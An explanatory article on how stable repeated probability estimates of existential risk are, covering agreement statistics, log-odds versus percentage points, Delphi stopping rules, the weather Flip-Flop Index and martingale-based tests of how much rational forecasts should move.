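# How Stable Are Repeated Estimates of Existential Risk, and Does Aggregation Make Them Steadier?

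## What does it mean to estimate existential risk repeatedly?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will go extinct or suffer some other disaster that permanently ends its long-term prospects. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have put numbers on this risk for decades. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 such estimates, covering 13 kinds of hazard. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) called a total risk of 10 to 20% for this century fairly typical among people who had examined the matter, and added that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgment.

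Researchers often ask the same question again, of the same people or others, to learn whether the danger is growing. Each later answer is a repeated estimate, and the difference between one estimate and the next is a revision. If the typical answer rises from 1% to 3%, the world may have become more dangerous, or the danger may be unchanged and people's answers may just vary from one time to the next.

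### What the probability refers to

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2013 Bostrom split the category into four. Humanity may die out before it reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that it could attain; survive but never reach maturity; reach it in a dismally and irremediably flawed form; or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. Only the first of these outcomes is extinction, and not every extinction counts. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe makes some end inevitable, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

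"Global catastrophe" is a broader and vaguer term. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that it has no single definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5% of humanity, so it counts as a global catastrophe under the first definition but not the second. The main surveys define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

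Survey questions about extinction need a threshold too. In *Conditional Trees*, a study of AI risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. A permanent loss of potential is much harder to write into a question, because no one could ever confirm that a loss was permanent.

There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so most researchers in this field use "probability" in the Bayesian sense, to mean a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. For Bostrom, the relevant probability is the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence now available. The right estimate can therefore change with new evidence even if the physical facts stay the same. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried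 that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people involved could not yet rule it out.

### Why nobody can usefully score the answer

In ordinary forecasting, forecasters receive a score once the outcome of a question is known. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, the Brier score is 2(1 − *f*)², which ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The logarithmic score is ln *f*, which is also 0 at best but has no lower limit, so a forecaster who calls something impossible scores minus infinity if it happens. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for this field because it is more sensitive to differences among low probabilities.

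The logarithmic rule can be applied to forecasts of human extinction by 2100, but if extinction happens, nobody will be left to work out the score. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that only a fool would bet on extinction, since the winner could never collect. If humanity survives, the score will come in 2100, too late for the decisions that needed the forecast, and it will carry very little information. A forecaster who had said 1% would get about −0.010, one who had said 0.1% would get −0.001, and one who had said zero would get a perfect score. Whenever humanity survives, the lowest forecast scores best, however unreasonable it was. A forecaster's average score over hundreds of separate questions would expose this kind of luck, but here there is only one question with one outcome.

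The historical record cannot include an event that killed everyone, because no one would be left to record it. Beard and colleagues discuss this effect as the "anthropic shadow".

One partial substitute, proposed by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) in *Reciprocal Scoring*, is to divide good forecasters into separate groups and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. Forecasters then get feedback within days instead of decades. But the score measures agreement, and Karger and colleagues concede in their 2022 report that two teams may converge because they share a misconception.

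Similarly, consistency over time doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone who answers 1% every year for thirty years may still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But if someone answers 1% on Monday and 10% on Thursday, having learned nothing in between, at least one answer must be wrong, and we can tell without waiting until 2100. The same 2022 report lists excessive volatility of estimates over time as noise that a good method should reduce.

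### Four reasons why two estimates differ

A survey's typical answer for the probability of extinction by 2100 might be 2% in March and 4% in September. The difference could have at least four explanations.

Respondents may change their estimates of existential risk because of news, meaning new information that justifies a revision. For example, they might raise their estimates after reading that a laboratory had shown that a small team could build a highly lethal virus from mail-order parts. A forecaster who uses news well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. This is the idea behind the martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present one.

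An estimate can also change when the respondent has learned nothing. Someone with a vague sense of "a few percent" might write 2% in March and 4% in September, but could as easily have written 4% first and then 2%. This variation, called noise, carries no information about the outcome. Estimates of very small probabilities seem especially prone to it. As Karger and colleagues note, psychologists have long known that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and otherwise tend to ignore it.

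An argument Bostrom made in 2013 suggests another reason repeated estimates may vary. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the analysis, and nearly all of it depends on those two 1 in 1,000 guesses. If the same person on another day puts the chance of a flaw at 1 in 100, their estimate of the risk is ten times as high.

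The third story is that different people answered. The March respondents were mostly economists. The September invitation went out just after a conference on catastrophic risk, and many attendees replied. No individual changed their mind. Estimates can differ enormously between people. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the risk of a pandemic from influenza research. Both analyses used the same simple model, but their results were more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

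Finally, the question may have changed. In March it may have been about extinction, and in September about "extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation", which covers more outcomes and so should get a higher estimate. Dates can also change the question, less visibly. "In the next hundred years" covers a different period each time someone asks, so the event being estimated changes slightly. "Before 2100" refers to the same event whenever someone asks, but each year that passes safely should, other things equal, slightly lower the estimate.

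### Five ways of repeating the question

Asking the same person the same question, in the same words, within days or weeks comes closest to isolating noise, because there is little time for news to change the answer. Test-retest reliability is how closely the second answers match the first. A respondent who remembers writing 2% may write it again to look consistent, which makes the noise appear smaller than it is.

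A panel is a fixed group of people who answer the same question more than once. When its members answer again after months, a researcher can see how each person's estimate changed, and the group's make-up affects the comparison only if people drop out. But two estimates alone don't show how much of a person's revision reflects new information and how much is random variation. Separating the two requires a longer series of estimates or some record of what the person learned in between. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results of the 2022 existential risk tournament, which used this kind of panel and collected forecasts in several stages over four months of debate.

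Large surveys of AI researchers tend to be repeated cross-sections, which ask a new sample the same question each time. If each sample represents the profession, the series tracks the profession's overall opinion. It cannot show that any individual revised an estimate, because a change in who responds looks the same as a change in belief.

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, members can enter or change a forecast at any time, and the published crowd forecast may move from day to day. This gives far more data points than any survey and lets researchers check whether the forecast moved on the day of an event. But the group of forecasters also changes over time. Some members never update their forecasts, so old answers can remain in the crowd forecast, and newcomers who see the current figure before they answer may move towards it. A stable crowd forecast may therefore reflect inattention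 or imitation as much as settled judgment.

The remaining method is to ask about the same risk in two forms, for instance as a percentage and as "one chance in how many", with no need to wait between them. A researcher can put both forms to the same people or give each form to a random half of a sample. Because there is no news between the answers and the people are the same or comparable, any gap larger than noise must come from the wording. Sometimes the two forms are logically linked. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a person gives a lower probability of war in the next three years than in one of those years alone. The longer period contains the shorter, so at least one answer is wrong, although the contradiction does not show which.

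### Turning many answers into one number

A group's estimate is usually the mean (the average of its members' answers) or the median (the middle answer when they are ranked). Suppose five respondents say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. Their mean is 9.3% and their median is 1%. If the last person changes their answer to 20%, the mean drops to 5.3% but the median stays at 1%, so the same group can look volatile or steady depending on which figure is reported.

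The median can also be unstable, because people favor round numbers. They write 1%, 5% or 10% far more often than 3.7%, a pattern statisticians call heaping. If five answers are 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 5%, and one person moves from 1% to 5%, the median rises from 1% to 5%, while the mean rises only from 2.6% to 3.4%.

The size of a revision also depends on the scale used to measure it. Moves from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, but the first doubles the estimated risk and the second barely changes it. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) for an event with probability *p*, capture this difference. The move from 1% to 2% is a change of 0.70 in log-odds, while the move from 50% to 51% is a change of 0.04. A move from 0.01% to 0.02% is only 0.01 percentage points, but it changes the log-odds by 0.69.

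It also matters whose answers go into an estimate. Many studies include both specialists and superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments. The best-known of these tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015, when, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a research agency of the US intelligence community funded five university teams to find better ways of drawing forecasts from crowds. The company Good Judgment Inc. now awards the title officially, but some studies use it a little more loosely. Of the eight superforecasters whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted, seven held the title and one had a comparable record. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that closed soon enough for the answers to be checked, unlike questions about 2100.

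### Why stability matters for setting priorities

Governments and foundations have limited money, and Beard and colleagues argue that choosing which dangers to spend it on requires numbers. Karger and colleagues would judge a policy by the absolute amount of risk it removes, relative to its cost. Under that rule, a change in the estimated risk directly changes how worthwhile a policy looks. Suppose a programme halves some risk. If this year's estimate of the risk is 0.1%, the programme removes 0.05 percentage points. If next year's is 1%, it removes 0.5 points for the same price and looks ten times as cost-effective. Karger and colleagues also mention officials who heed a risk only above some threshold, say 1%. An estimate that moved back and forth across that threshold would make them alternately heed and ignore the risk for no reason.

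How stable an estimate needs to be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, distinguish between predicting a catastrophe, which requires an accurate probability, and ranking risks, which only requires knowing which is more likely. For coordinating different groups, even an agreed upper or lower bound may be enough. A ranking stays the same if all the estimates double, but it can reverse if the estimate for pandemics varies between 1% and 3% while the estimate for nuclear war stays at 2%.

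A tenfold error in a probability can change which existential risk gets funding, and whether some other benefit is worth a little extra danger. It hardly affects whether existential risk deserves attention at all, if the stakes are as large as Bostrom reckons. He estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

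Faster scientific progress is an example of the second kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs its gains in income and health against the dangers of new technology, using forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 143 times as high as the superforecasters'. Someone who thinks civilisation would otherwise prosper for more than a century could reasonably support faster science at the lower risk and oppose it at the higher one. If a single panel's answers changed by a similar factor from one year to the next, the advice on funding science could reverse.

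## How is agreement between repeated estimates measured?

Researchers who put the same question to a panel twice must decide what counts as the same answer. Psychologists face this problem when they check a new questionnaire, and Aldridge, Dovey and Wade (2017), in *Assessing test-retest reliability of psychological measures*, distinguish two standards. "Relative consistency" requires only that people keep their places in the ranking, so whoever gave the highest estimate in March also gives the highest in September. "Agreement" requires each person to give the same number again. If every panel member doubled their estimate of extinction risk, relative consistency would be perfect, but there would be no agreement. For existential risk, agreement usually matters more, because decisions depend on how large the risk is rather than on how respondents rank.

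### Five people, two answers each

Suppose five people estimate the probability of extinction by 2100 and then answer the same question again some time later.

| Person | First answer | Second answer | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.1 | +0.69 |
| B | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.70 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 20% | +10 | +0.81 |
| E | 20% | 15% | −5 | −0.35 |

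The median is 5% both times, although four of the five people changed their answers. The mean rises from 7.2% to 8.1%, which also understates how much individuals moved, because the increases and decreases partly cancel. Measuring that movement requires a statistic that compares each person's two answers.

The simplest measure is the mean absolute change, Σ|*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*|/*n*, where *xᵢ* is person *i*'s first answer, *yᵢ* is the second and *n* is the number of people. Here it is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0 + 10 + 5)/5, or 3.1 percentage points. This average doesn't show who moved or in which direction. D and E account for nearly all of the change, but the result would be the same if all five people had moved up by 3.1 points.

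A researcher can also report the share of people whose two estimates differ by no more than some tolerance *c*, so that |*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *c*. With a tolerance of one percentage point, A, B and C count as stable, so the share is 60%. This share is easy to explain to a policymaker, but it would still be 60% if D had moved to 90% instead of 20%. It also depends heavily on *c*, and Aldridge and colleagues recommend fixing and justifying the tolerance before looking at the data.

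Limits of agreement, introduced by the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, give a range for the change in a typical person's answer. Each person's change is *dᵢ* = *yᵢ* − *xᵢ*, and the limits are *d̄* ± 1.96*s*, where *d̄* is the mean change and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall inside the limits. In the example, *d̄* is 0.92 and *s* is 5.5, so the limits run from −9.9 to +11.7 percentage points. These limits are very rough with only five people, but the method separates a shift that everyone shares (*d̄*) from individual scatter (*s*).

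Aldridge and colleagues illustrate why the scatter matters with data from 34 people who rated pizza twice on a scale from 0 to 20. The mean difference was only 0.71, and a standard test found no significant difference between the two occasions. But the limits of agreement ran from −5.7 to 7.2, so one person's two ratings could differ by a third of the scale.

### What correlations leave out

Many studies report a test-retest correlation instead. The usual version, Pearson's *r*, is

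*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²],

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the means of the first and second answers. It equals 1 when the pairs lie exactly on any rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. For the five people above it is 0.80.

Repeated estimates can correlate highly even when they differ greatly. If all five had doubled their answers, the mean would have risen from 7.2% to 14.4%, but the correlation would have been 1. Aldridge and colleagues give a similar example with three teachers marking the same 14 exam scripts. The second teacher's marks were about 1.5 points higher on average than the first's. The third teacher's marks, which Aldridge and colleagues constructed as an illustration, were about 46 points higher. Both sets correlated at 0.99 with the first teacher's marks.

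The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes closer to measuring agreement. It compares the variation between people with the variation between each person's own answers. For two waves, the simplest version is (*B* − *W*)/(*B* + *W*). Here *W* = Σ(*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²/(2*n*) measures variation within people, and *B* = 2Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)²/(*n* − 1) measures variation between them, where *mᵢ* is the average of person *i*'s two answers and *m̄* is the average of all the answers. In the example, the ICC is 0.83. If everyone had doubled their answer, it would have been 0.70, while the Pearson correlation would have been 1. For the teachers whose marks were 46 points apart, a closely related version of the ICC was 0.16.

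Six versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) are in common use, and some of them don't count a uniform shift between sets of estimates as disagreement. When Aldridge and colleagues put all three teachers into one calculation, a version that measures agreement gave 0.18 and a version that measures consistency gave 0.49. The consistency version was the default in a widely used statistics program, so if a study reports "ICC = 0.8" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether such a shift was counted.

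Both kinds of correlation also depend on how much people differ from one another. If two groups revise their answers by equal amounts, the group with the wider spread of opinion gets the higher correlation. This is a serious problem for existential risk estimates, which vary enormously. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, reanalysed the forecasts from the 2022 existential risk tournament after converting them to annual risks. For extinction from any cause, the forecast at the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the forecast at the 5th. If forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that spread, and each contains random error of about a factor of three, the test-retest correlation of the logarithms would still be about 0.89, even though the same person's two answers would typically differ by a factor of three or more. A high correlation in this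 field may therefore show little more than that people who gave relatively low estimates the first time did so again.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

All of these statistics can use either percentage points or log-odds, and the choice can change the result a lot. In the five-person example, D's move from 10% to 20% accounts for 10 of the 15.6 percentage points of total movement, while A's move from 0.1% to 0.2% accounts for only 0.1. In log-odds, D's change is 0.81 and A's is 0.69, so A's counts almost as much. E's five-point drop is the second largest change in percentage points but the smallest in log-odds, apart from C, whose estimate didn't change.

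The correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.95 when the same ten answers are converted to log-odds. The mean absolute change is 0.51, so a typical person's odds rose or fell by a factor of about 1.7. The share of people within a band also changes, because a tolerance in log-odds limits the ratio by which a person's odds can change. If a change in odds of less than a factor of 1.5 counts as stable, only C and E are stable. Under the one-point rule, A and B were stable and E was not.

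Limits of agreement make more sense in log-odds here, because in percentage points the lower limit was a fall of 9.9 points, which is impossible for someone who started at 0.1%. In log-odds the limits were −1.19 and +1.37, so the odds could fall to about 30% of their first value or nearly quadruple. For someone who started at 0.1%, the limits for the second answer are 0.03% and 0.4%, and for someone who started at 10%, they are about 3% and 30%.

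The better scale depends on the purpose. Someone dividing a budget between several risks needs percentage points, since a rise from 10% to 20% adds a hundred times as much expected harm as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Percentage points nearly hide large proportional changes in tiny risks, but log-odds can exaggerate them. A change from one in a billion to one in ten million is about as large in log-odds as a change from 1% to 50%, though probably few respondents could explain the difference between the first two numbers. Reporting results on both scales takes little effort and lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice.

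### Answers of exactly zero

A probability of zero has no log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Log-odds fall without limit as the probability approaches zero, so any revision from zero to a positive probability would be infinitely large on this scale.

In the 2022 tournament data, Grilo counted 5 zeros among 157 forecasts of extinction by 2100, 7 among 163 for extinction caused by AI, and 10 among 161 for extinction caused by nuclear war. Most of the zeros came from superforecasters, including all five for extinction overall. Grilo suspects that the people who answered zero meant "astronomically low" and not literally impossible, which seems likely. Grilo left the zeros out of the averages.

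Leaving out answers of zero is reasonable for a single survey but risky for a retest. It removes the most optimistic people, and it discards both answers from someone who said 0% the first time and 0.1% the second, which may be the kind of instability the researcher wants to find. The alternative is to replace zero with a small positive number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If zero becomes 0.01%, a move from zero to 0.1% is a change of 2.3 in log-odds. If zero becomes one in a billion, the same move is a change of 13.8, more than five times the combined changes of all five people in the example. A careful researcher would try more than one replacement and also report a statistic that does not need one, such as Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks of the answers.

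### Stability between rounds in Delphi studies

Researchers have used Delphi surveys to collect repeated judgments for decades. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the early 1950s. A panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds, and between rounds each member sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, say that the organisers should ideally continue until the answers show some stability.

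An early rule for recognising that point came from an experiment by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, in which a class of transport planners gave weights to nine goals. The organiser draws a histogram of the answers in each round and adds up the absolute differences between the bars in one round and the next. The organiser then halves the total, because each person who moves leaves one bar and joins another, and divides by the number of participants. Suppose ten people say 1%, six say 5% and four say 10% in round one, and the numbers in round two are eight, eight and four. The differences add up to four, half of that is two, and two out of 20 people is a net change of 10%.

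Scheibe and colleagues treated a net change under 15% as stable. They chose this level after noticing that some participants changed their answer even when it was already the group's most common one, which they described as "a type of internal system noise". By the third round, eight of the nine goals met the standard. The ninth had become less stable, with its net change rising from 24% after the second round to 33% after the third.

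The rule measures the stability of the group as a whole, so it misses individual changes that cancel out. If four people move from 1% to 5% and four others move from 5% to 1%, the histogram does not change and the rule gives a net change of zero, even though eight people changed their minds.

Later authors have proposed many other tests, and some of them are worse. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, list several, including the correlation between rounds and the paired *t*-test, which checks whether the average change differs from zero by more than chance would explain. They illustrate the *t*-test with invented ratings from 11 experts. The *p*-value is 0.18, so they conclude that there was little change and the organiser can drop the question. But ten of the 11 experts had changed their rating, by an average of 1.9 points on a scale of 1 to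 5, and the correlation between the rounds was only 0.04, so the first-round ratings barely predicted the second-round ones. The average change was not statistically significant because the rises and falls partly cancelled out and the group was small.

In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) measured agreement in a real Delphi study with 12 participants and three rounds. They used kappa, a measure for answers that fall into categories. If *pₒ* is the share of people who gave the same answer twice and *pₑ* is the share who would do so by chance, kappa is (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Across eight statements, kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.70 between the first and second rounds, and from 0.49 to 0.84 between the second and third. The average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, which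 fits the idea that opinions settle. Between the first round and the last, however, the average was only 0.51, because modest changes from round to round had added up.

These figures reflect more than noise, because Delphi participants see what their colleagues think before answering again, and some of the early movement is a response to that information. Participants also drop out. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies and found that where panels did not grow, the final round had on average 19% fewer members than the first. If the people who leave tend to hold minority views, those who remain will look more settled than the original panel was.

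Few organisers check stability. Only 9% of the studies in that review used it as a reason to stop, while 30% stopped after a preset number of rounds, 23% stopped when the panel reached consensus, and 46% gave no clear reason (some studies had more than one). *The Delphi Technique* (1986), an experiment with six rounds, found that groups became stable only after the fourth round, but most of the health studies stopped after two or three.

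### Flip-flops in weather forecasts

Meteorologists deal with longer series of forecasts. A weather service may forecast Saturday's temperature every day for a week, with each new forecast replacing the last. Some change is desirable because successive forecasts reflect both new observations and the shorter wait until the event (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). But a forecast that goes up, comes down and goes up again annoys users.

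The Flip-Flop Index, which researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology developed, measures this back-and-forth movement. For *n* successive forecasts of one event, it is

[Σ|*fᵢ* − *fᵢ₊₁*| − (highest forecast − lowest forecast)] / (*n* − 2).

The sum of the changes is the total distance the forecast moved, and the range is how far it would have moved if it had covered the same values in one direction. A tutorial for scores, a software package for evaluating forecasts, gives the example of seven temperature forecasts of 28, 25, 26, 20, 18, 23 and 21 degrees. The changes add up to 19 degrees and the range is 10, so the index is (19 − 10)/5, or 1.8 degrees. A series that fell steadily from 28 to 21 would score zero.

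*Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains the index through the decisions of people who use forecasts. Someone may plan a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40% and a museum visit otherwise. For three successive forecasts, the index is the width of the range of thresholds at which a person would change plans twice. The same reasoning works for existential risk. If annual surveys give 2%, 4% and 3%, the index is one percentage point, and an official who acts on risks above 3.5% would start a programme and then cancel it. If the surveys give 2%, 3% and 4%, the index is zero.

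A forecaster can score zero and still update too slowly. One who moves gradually from 2% to 10% over eight years scores zero, even if all the evidence was available in the first year. The index also does not measure accuracy. The scores tutorial includes two artificial sets of forecasts with identical squared errors, but the index exceeded one degree in 19% of the series in one set and 85% in the other.

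Large flip-flops are fairly rare in real forecasts. Griffiths and colleagues adapted the index to wind direction and applied it to official forecasts for southern Australia in the winter of 2020. The index reached 30 degrees in 9% of the series that ran from seven to five days ahead, and in 3% of those that ran from three days to one day ahead. In northern Australia, short-range forecasts flip-flopped more in summer than in winter. They attribute this to the less stable summer climate, not to a difference in skill. Instability can therefore come from what is being forecast as well as from the forecaster.

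Published forecasts may also look steadier than the forecasters' actual opinions. *Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Foley and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the index, reports that meteorologists are reluctant to change a published forecast if they think they may have to change it back. Experts who have publicly stated a probability of human extinction might well feel the same reluctance.

### How long to wait before asking again

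In research on professional judgment, the facts of the case stay the same between the two answers, as when a doctor reads the same patient's file twice. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of this kind in which professionals made judgments resembling their daily work. Nearly all the studies came from medicine and psychology, meteorology, personnel management or business. Some repeated a case within a single session, and others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between the fields and between the two designs, so no single figure is typical of professionals in general. Ashton concluded that knowledge of this basic property of human judgment was "quite meager".

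The length of the gap matters for two reasons, which a little algebra makes clear. Let a person's first answer, in log-odds, be a settled belief plus a random error with standard deviation σ. By the second occasion, news has changed the belief by an amount with standard deviation ν, and there is a new random error. If the person remembers the first answer and repeats it, the two errors will have a correlation, ρ. Provided that the news is unrelated to the errors, the variance of the revision is

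ν² + 2σ²(1 − ρ).

ν is close to zero after an hour but may be large after a year, while ρ may fall from close to 1 to close to zero over the same period. If σ is 0.5 and there is no news or memory, revisions will have a standard deviation of 0.71. If memory gives a correlation of 0.8, that drops to 0.32, and the researcher will think people are much steadier than they are. If memory has faded but news has arrived with ν at 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.93, and a researcher who treats all of it as noise will think people are less steady than they are.

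There is some evidence that seeing an old answer has this anchoring effect. Schifano and Niederberger cite a randomised experiment on urban sustainability in which experts revised their judgments less often when shown their previous response. Nearly half of the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed showed people their earlier answers.

A researcher studying medical judgment can hide a repeated case among dozens of similar ones so that the doctor does not recognise it. This is much harder with existential risk, because most people will notice that they are being asked the same question again. A more practical design asks the panel three times, perhaps at the start, after a month and after a year. If people have forgotten their first answers within a month and little has happened, the variance of the changes over the first gap gives an estimate of 2σ², and the extra variance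 over the longer gap gives an estimate of ν². Both conditions are uncertain, particularly in a field where a month can bring a lot of news. With a longer series of answers, a researcher can instead compare the total movement with the fall in uncertainty, without guessing when the news arrived.

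## How much should an estimate move as new information arrives?

When a forecaster estimates the same risk every year, probability theory limits how the series of estimates can behave, even if we don't know what the forecaster learned between them. To judge any single revision, we would need to know what new information prompted it.

### Today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's

Someone who expects to learn something relevant next year can account for the possibilities in today's estimate. In an essay on AI risk from the months after GPT-4 came out, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

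People who fail to anticipate their own reactions can lose money. In Carlsmith's example, a person wrongly expects that seeing a scary-smart GPT-6 would leave their probability of catastrophe at only 20%. They hold a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, and they agree to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out that way. When it does, their probability is 50%, so they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

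In general, let *pₜ* be a forecaster's probability given everything known at time *t*. Averaging next year's probability over everything the forecaster might learn gives back today's:

E[*pₜ₊₁* | what is known at *t*] = *pₜ*.

A forecaster's estimates have the martingale property if the current estimate always equals the expected value of later ones. Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, points out that this holds automatically for anyone who updates by the rules of conditional probability, even if they are wrong about the world. Someone with a badly mistaken theory of pandemics can have estimates that form a martingale under the probabilities that theory assigns.

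Because a probability can't fall below zero, the property also limits how likely someone with a low estimate can think a large rise is. As Carlsmith notes, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will grow *x*-fold. If someone at 1% saw a 20% chance of reaching 10%, the average of their possible future estimates would be at least 2%, so their current estimate would be too low. Carlsmith had once put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that at that point, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

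The martingale property applies to probabilities but not to log-odds. If a forecaster at 3% is equally likely to move to 1% or 5%, the average probability stays at 3%, but the average log-odds fall from −3.48 to −3.77. A researcher who averages changes in log-odds will therefore find that low estimates drift downward even when the forecasters are perfectly rational.

### Movement and uncertainty

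In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the martingale property into a test of how much an estimate moves. They define movement as the sum of the squared revisions, and the uncertainty of an estimate *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

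The proof needs only one revision, from *p* to *q*. The movement is (*q* − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the fall from the movement gives the excess movement:

(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = 2*p*² − 2*pq* − *p* + *q* = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The forecaster knows *p* before the revision, so 1 − 2*p* is fixed. By the martingale property, the average of *q* − *p* is zero, so the average excess movement is zero too. This is true of every revision and therefore of their sum. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, no uncertainty remains, and the expected movement over the whole series is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first estimate.

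Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 5/16. Each case has a probability of one half, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

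The proof does not depend on what the news was or when it arrived. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) accordingly describes the theorem as giving the "correct" amount of volatility without any need to know how the evidence came about. The revisions must be squared, though. If we added up absolute changes, as the Flip-Flop Index does, a rational forecaster who moved in very small steps could reach any total.

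The theorem also does not determine whether the movement comes in many small revisions or a few large ones. Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, imagines an estimate that moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 of movement, so an estimate that starts at 50% needs 2,500 steps on average. From 1% the average is 99 steps, but half of the series end after a single step. Lawrence, a commenter on the post, offered a model in which doom has a 50% chance of arriving without warning at a random moment in the next ten years. The estimate then falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and the expected number of weeks with a change above one point is only 0.5. Both patterns are rational, and Kwa and Lawrence agreed that the right number of revisions depends on how evidence arrives.

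### A movement budget for a 3% risk

An estimate of 3% has an uncertainty of 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291. A rational forecaster should expect the squared changes in the estimate to add up to that amount before learning the answer. Each swing between 3% and 6% adds 0.03², or 0.0009, so 32 swings nearly reach the expected total and the 33rd exceeds it. Someone who swung once a month would exceed it in under three years, and after an even number of swings would be back at 3% and no closer to an answer.

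We might therefore expect the test to be good at catching people who waver. But at low probabilities it responds much more strongly to a trend. The formula gives these values of excess movement:

| Path of the estimate | Excess movement |
|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | +0.0282 |
| 6% to 3% | −0.0264 |
| 3% to 6% and back to 3% | +0.0018 |

A single lasting rise from 3% to 6% adds as much excess movement as nearly 16 round trips between those values, because moving up from a low probability increases the forecaster's uncertainty instead of reducing it. When *p* is small, 1 − 2*p* is close to 1, and the excess movement of the whole series is roughly the last estimate minus the first. If a panel's estimates of AI risk have risen and the test finds excess movement, that result adds little to the fact that they rose.

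Part of this comes from using squares. Augenblick and Rabin note that the same equality holds if we measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy and movement by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The excess from one revision is then (*q* − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]. On this measure, a round trip between 3% and 6% counts about a fifth as much as a lasting rise, instead of a sixteenth, so it would be better for finding jitter in estimates of small risks.

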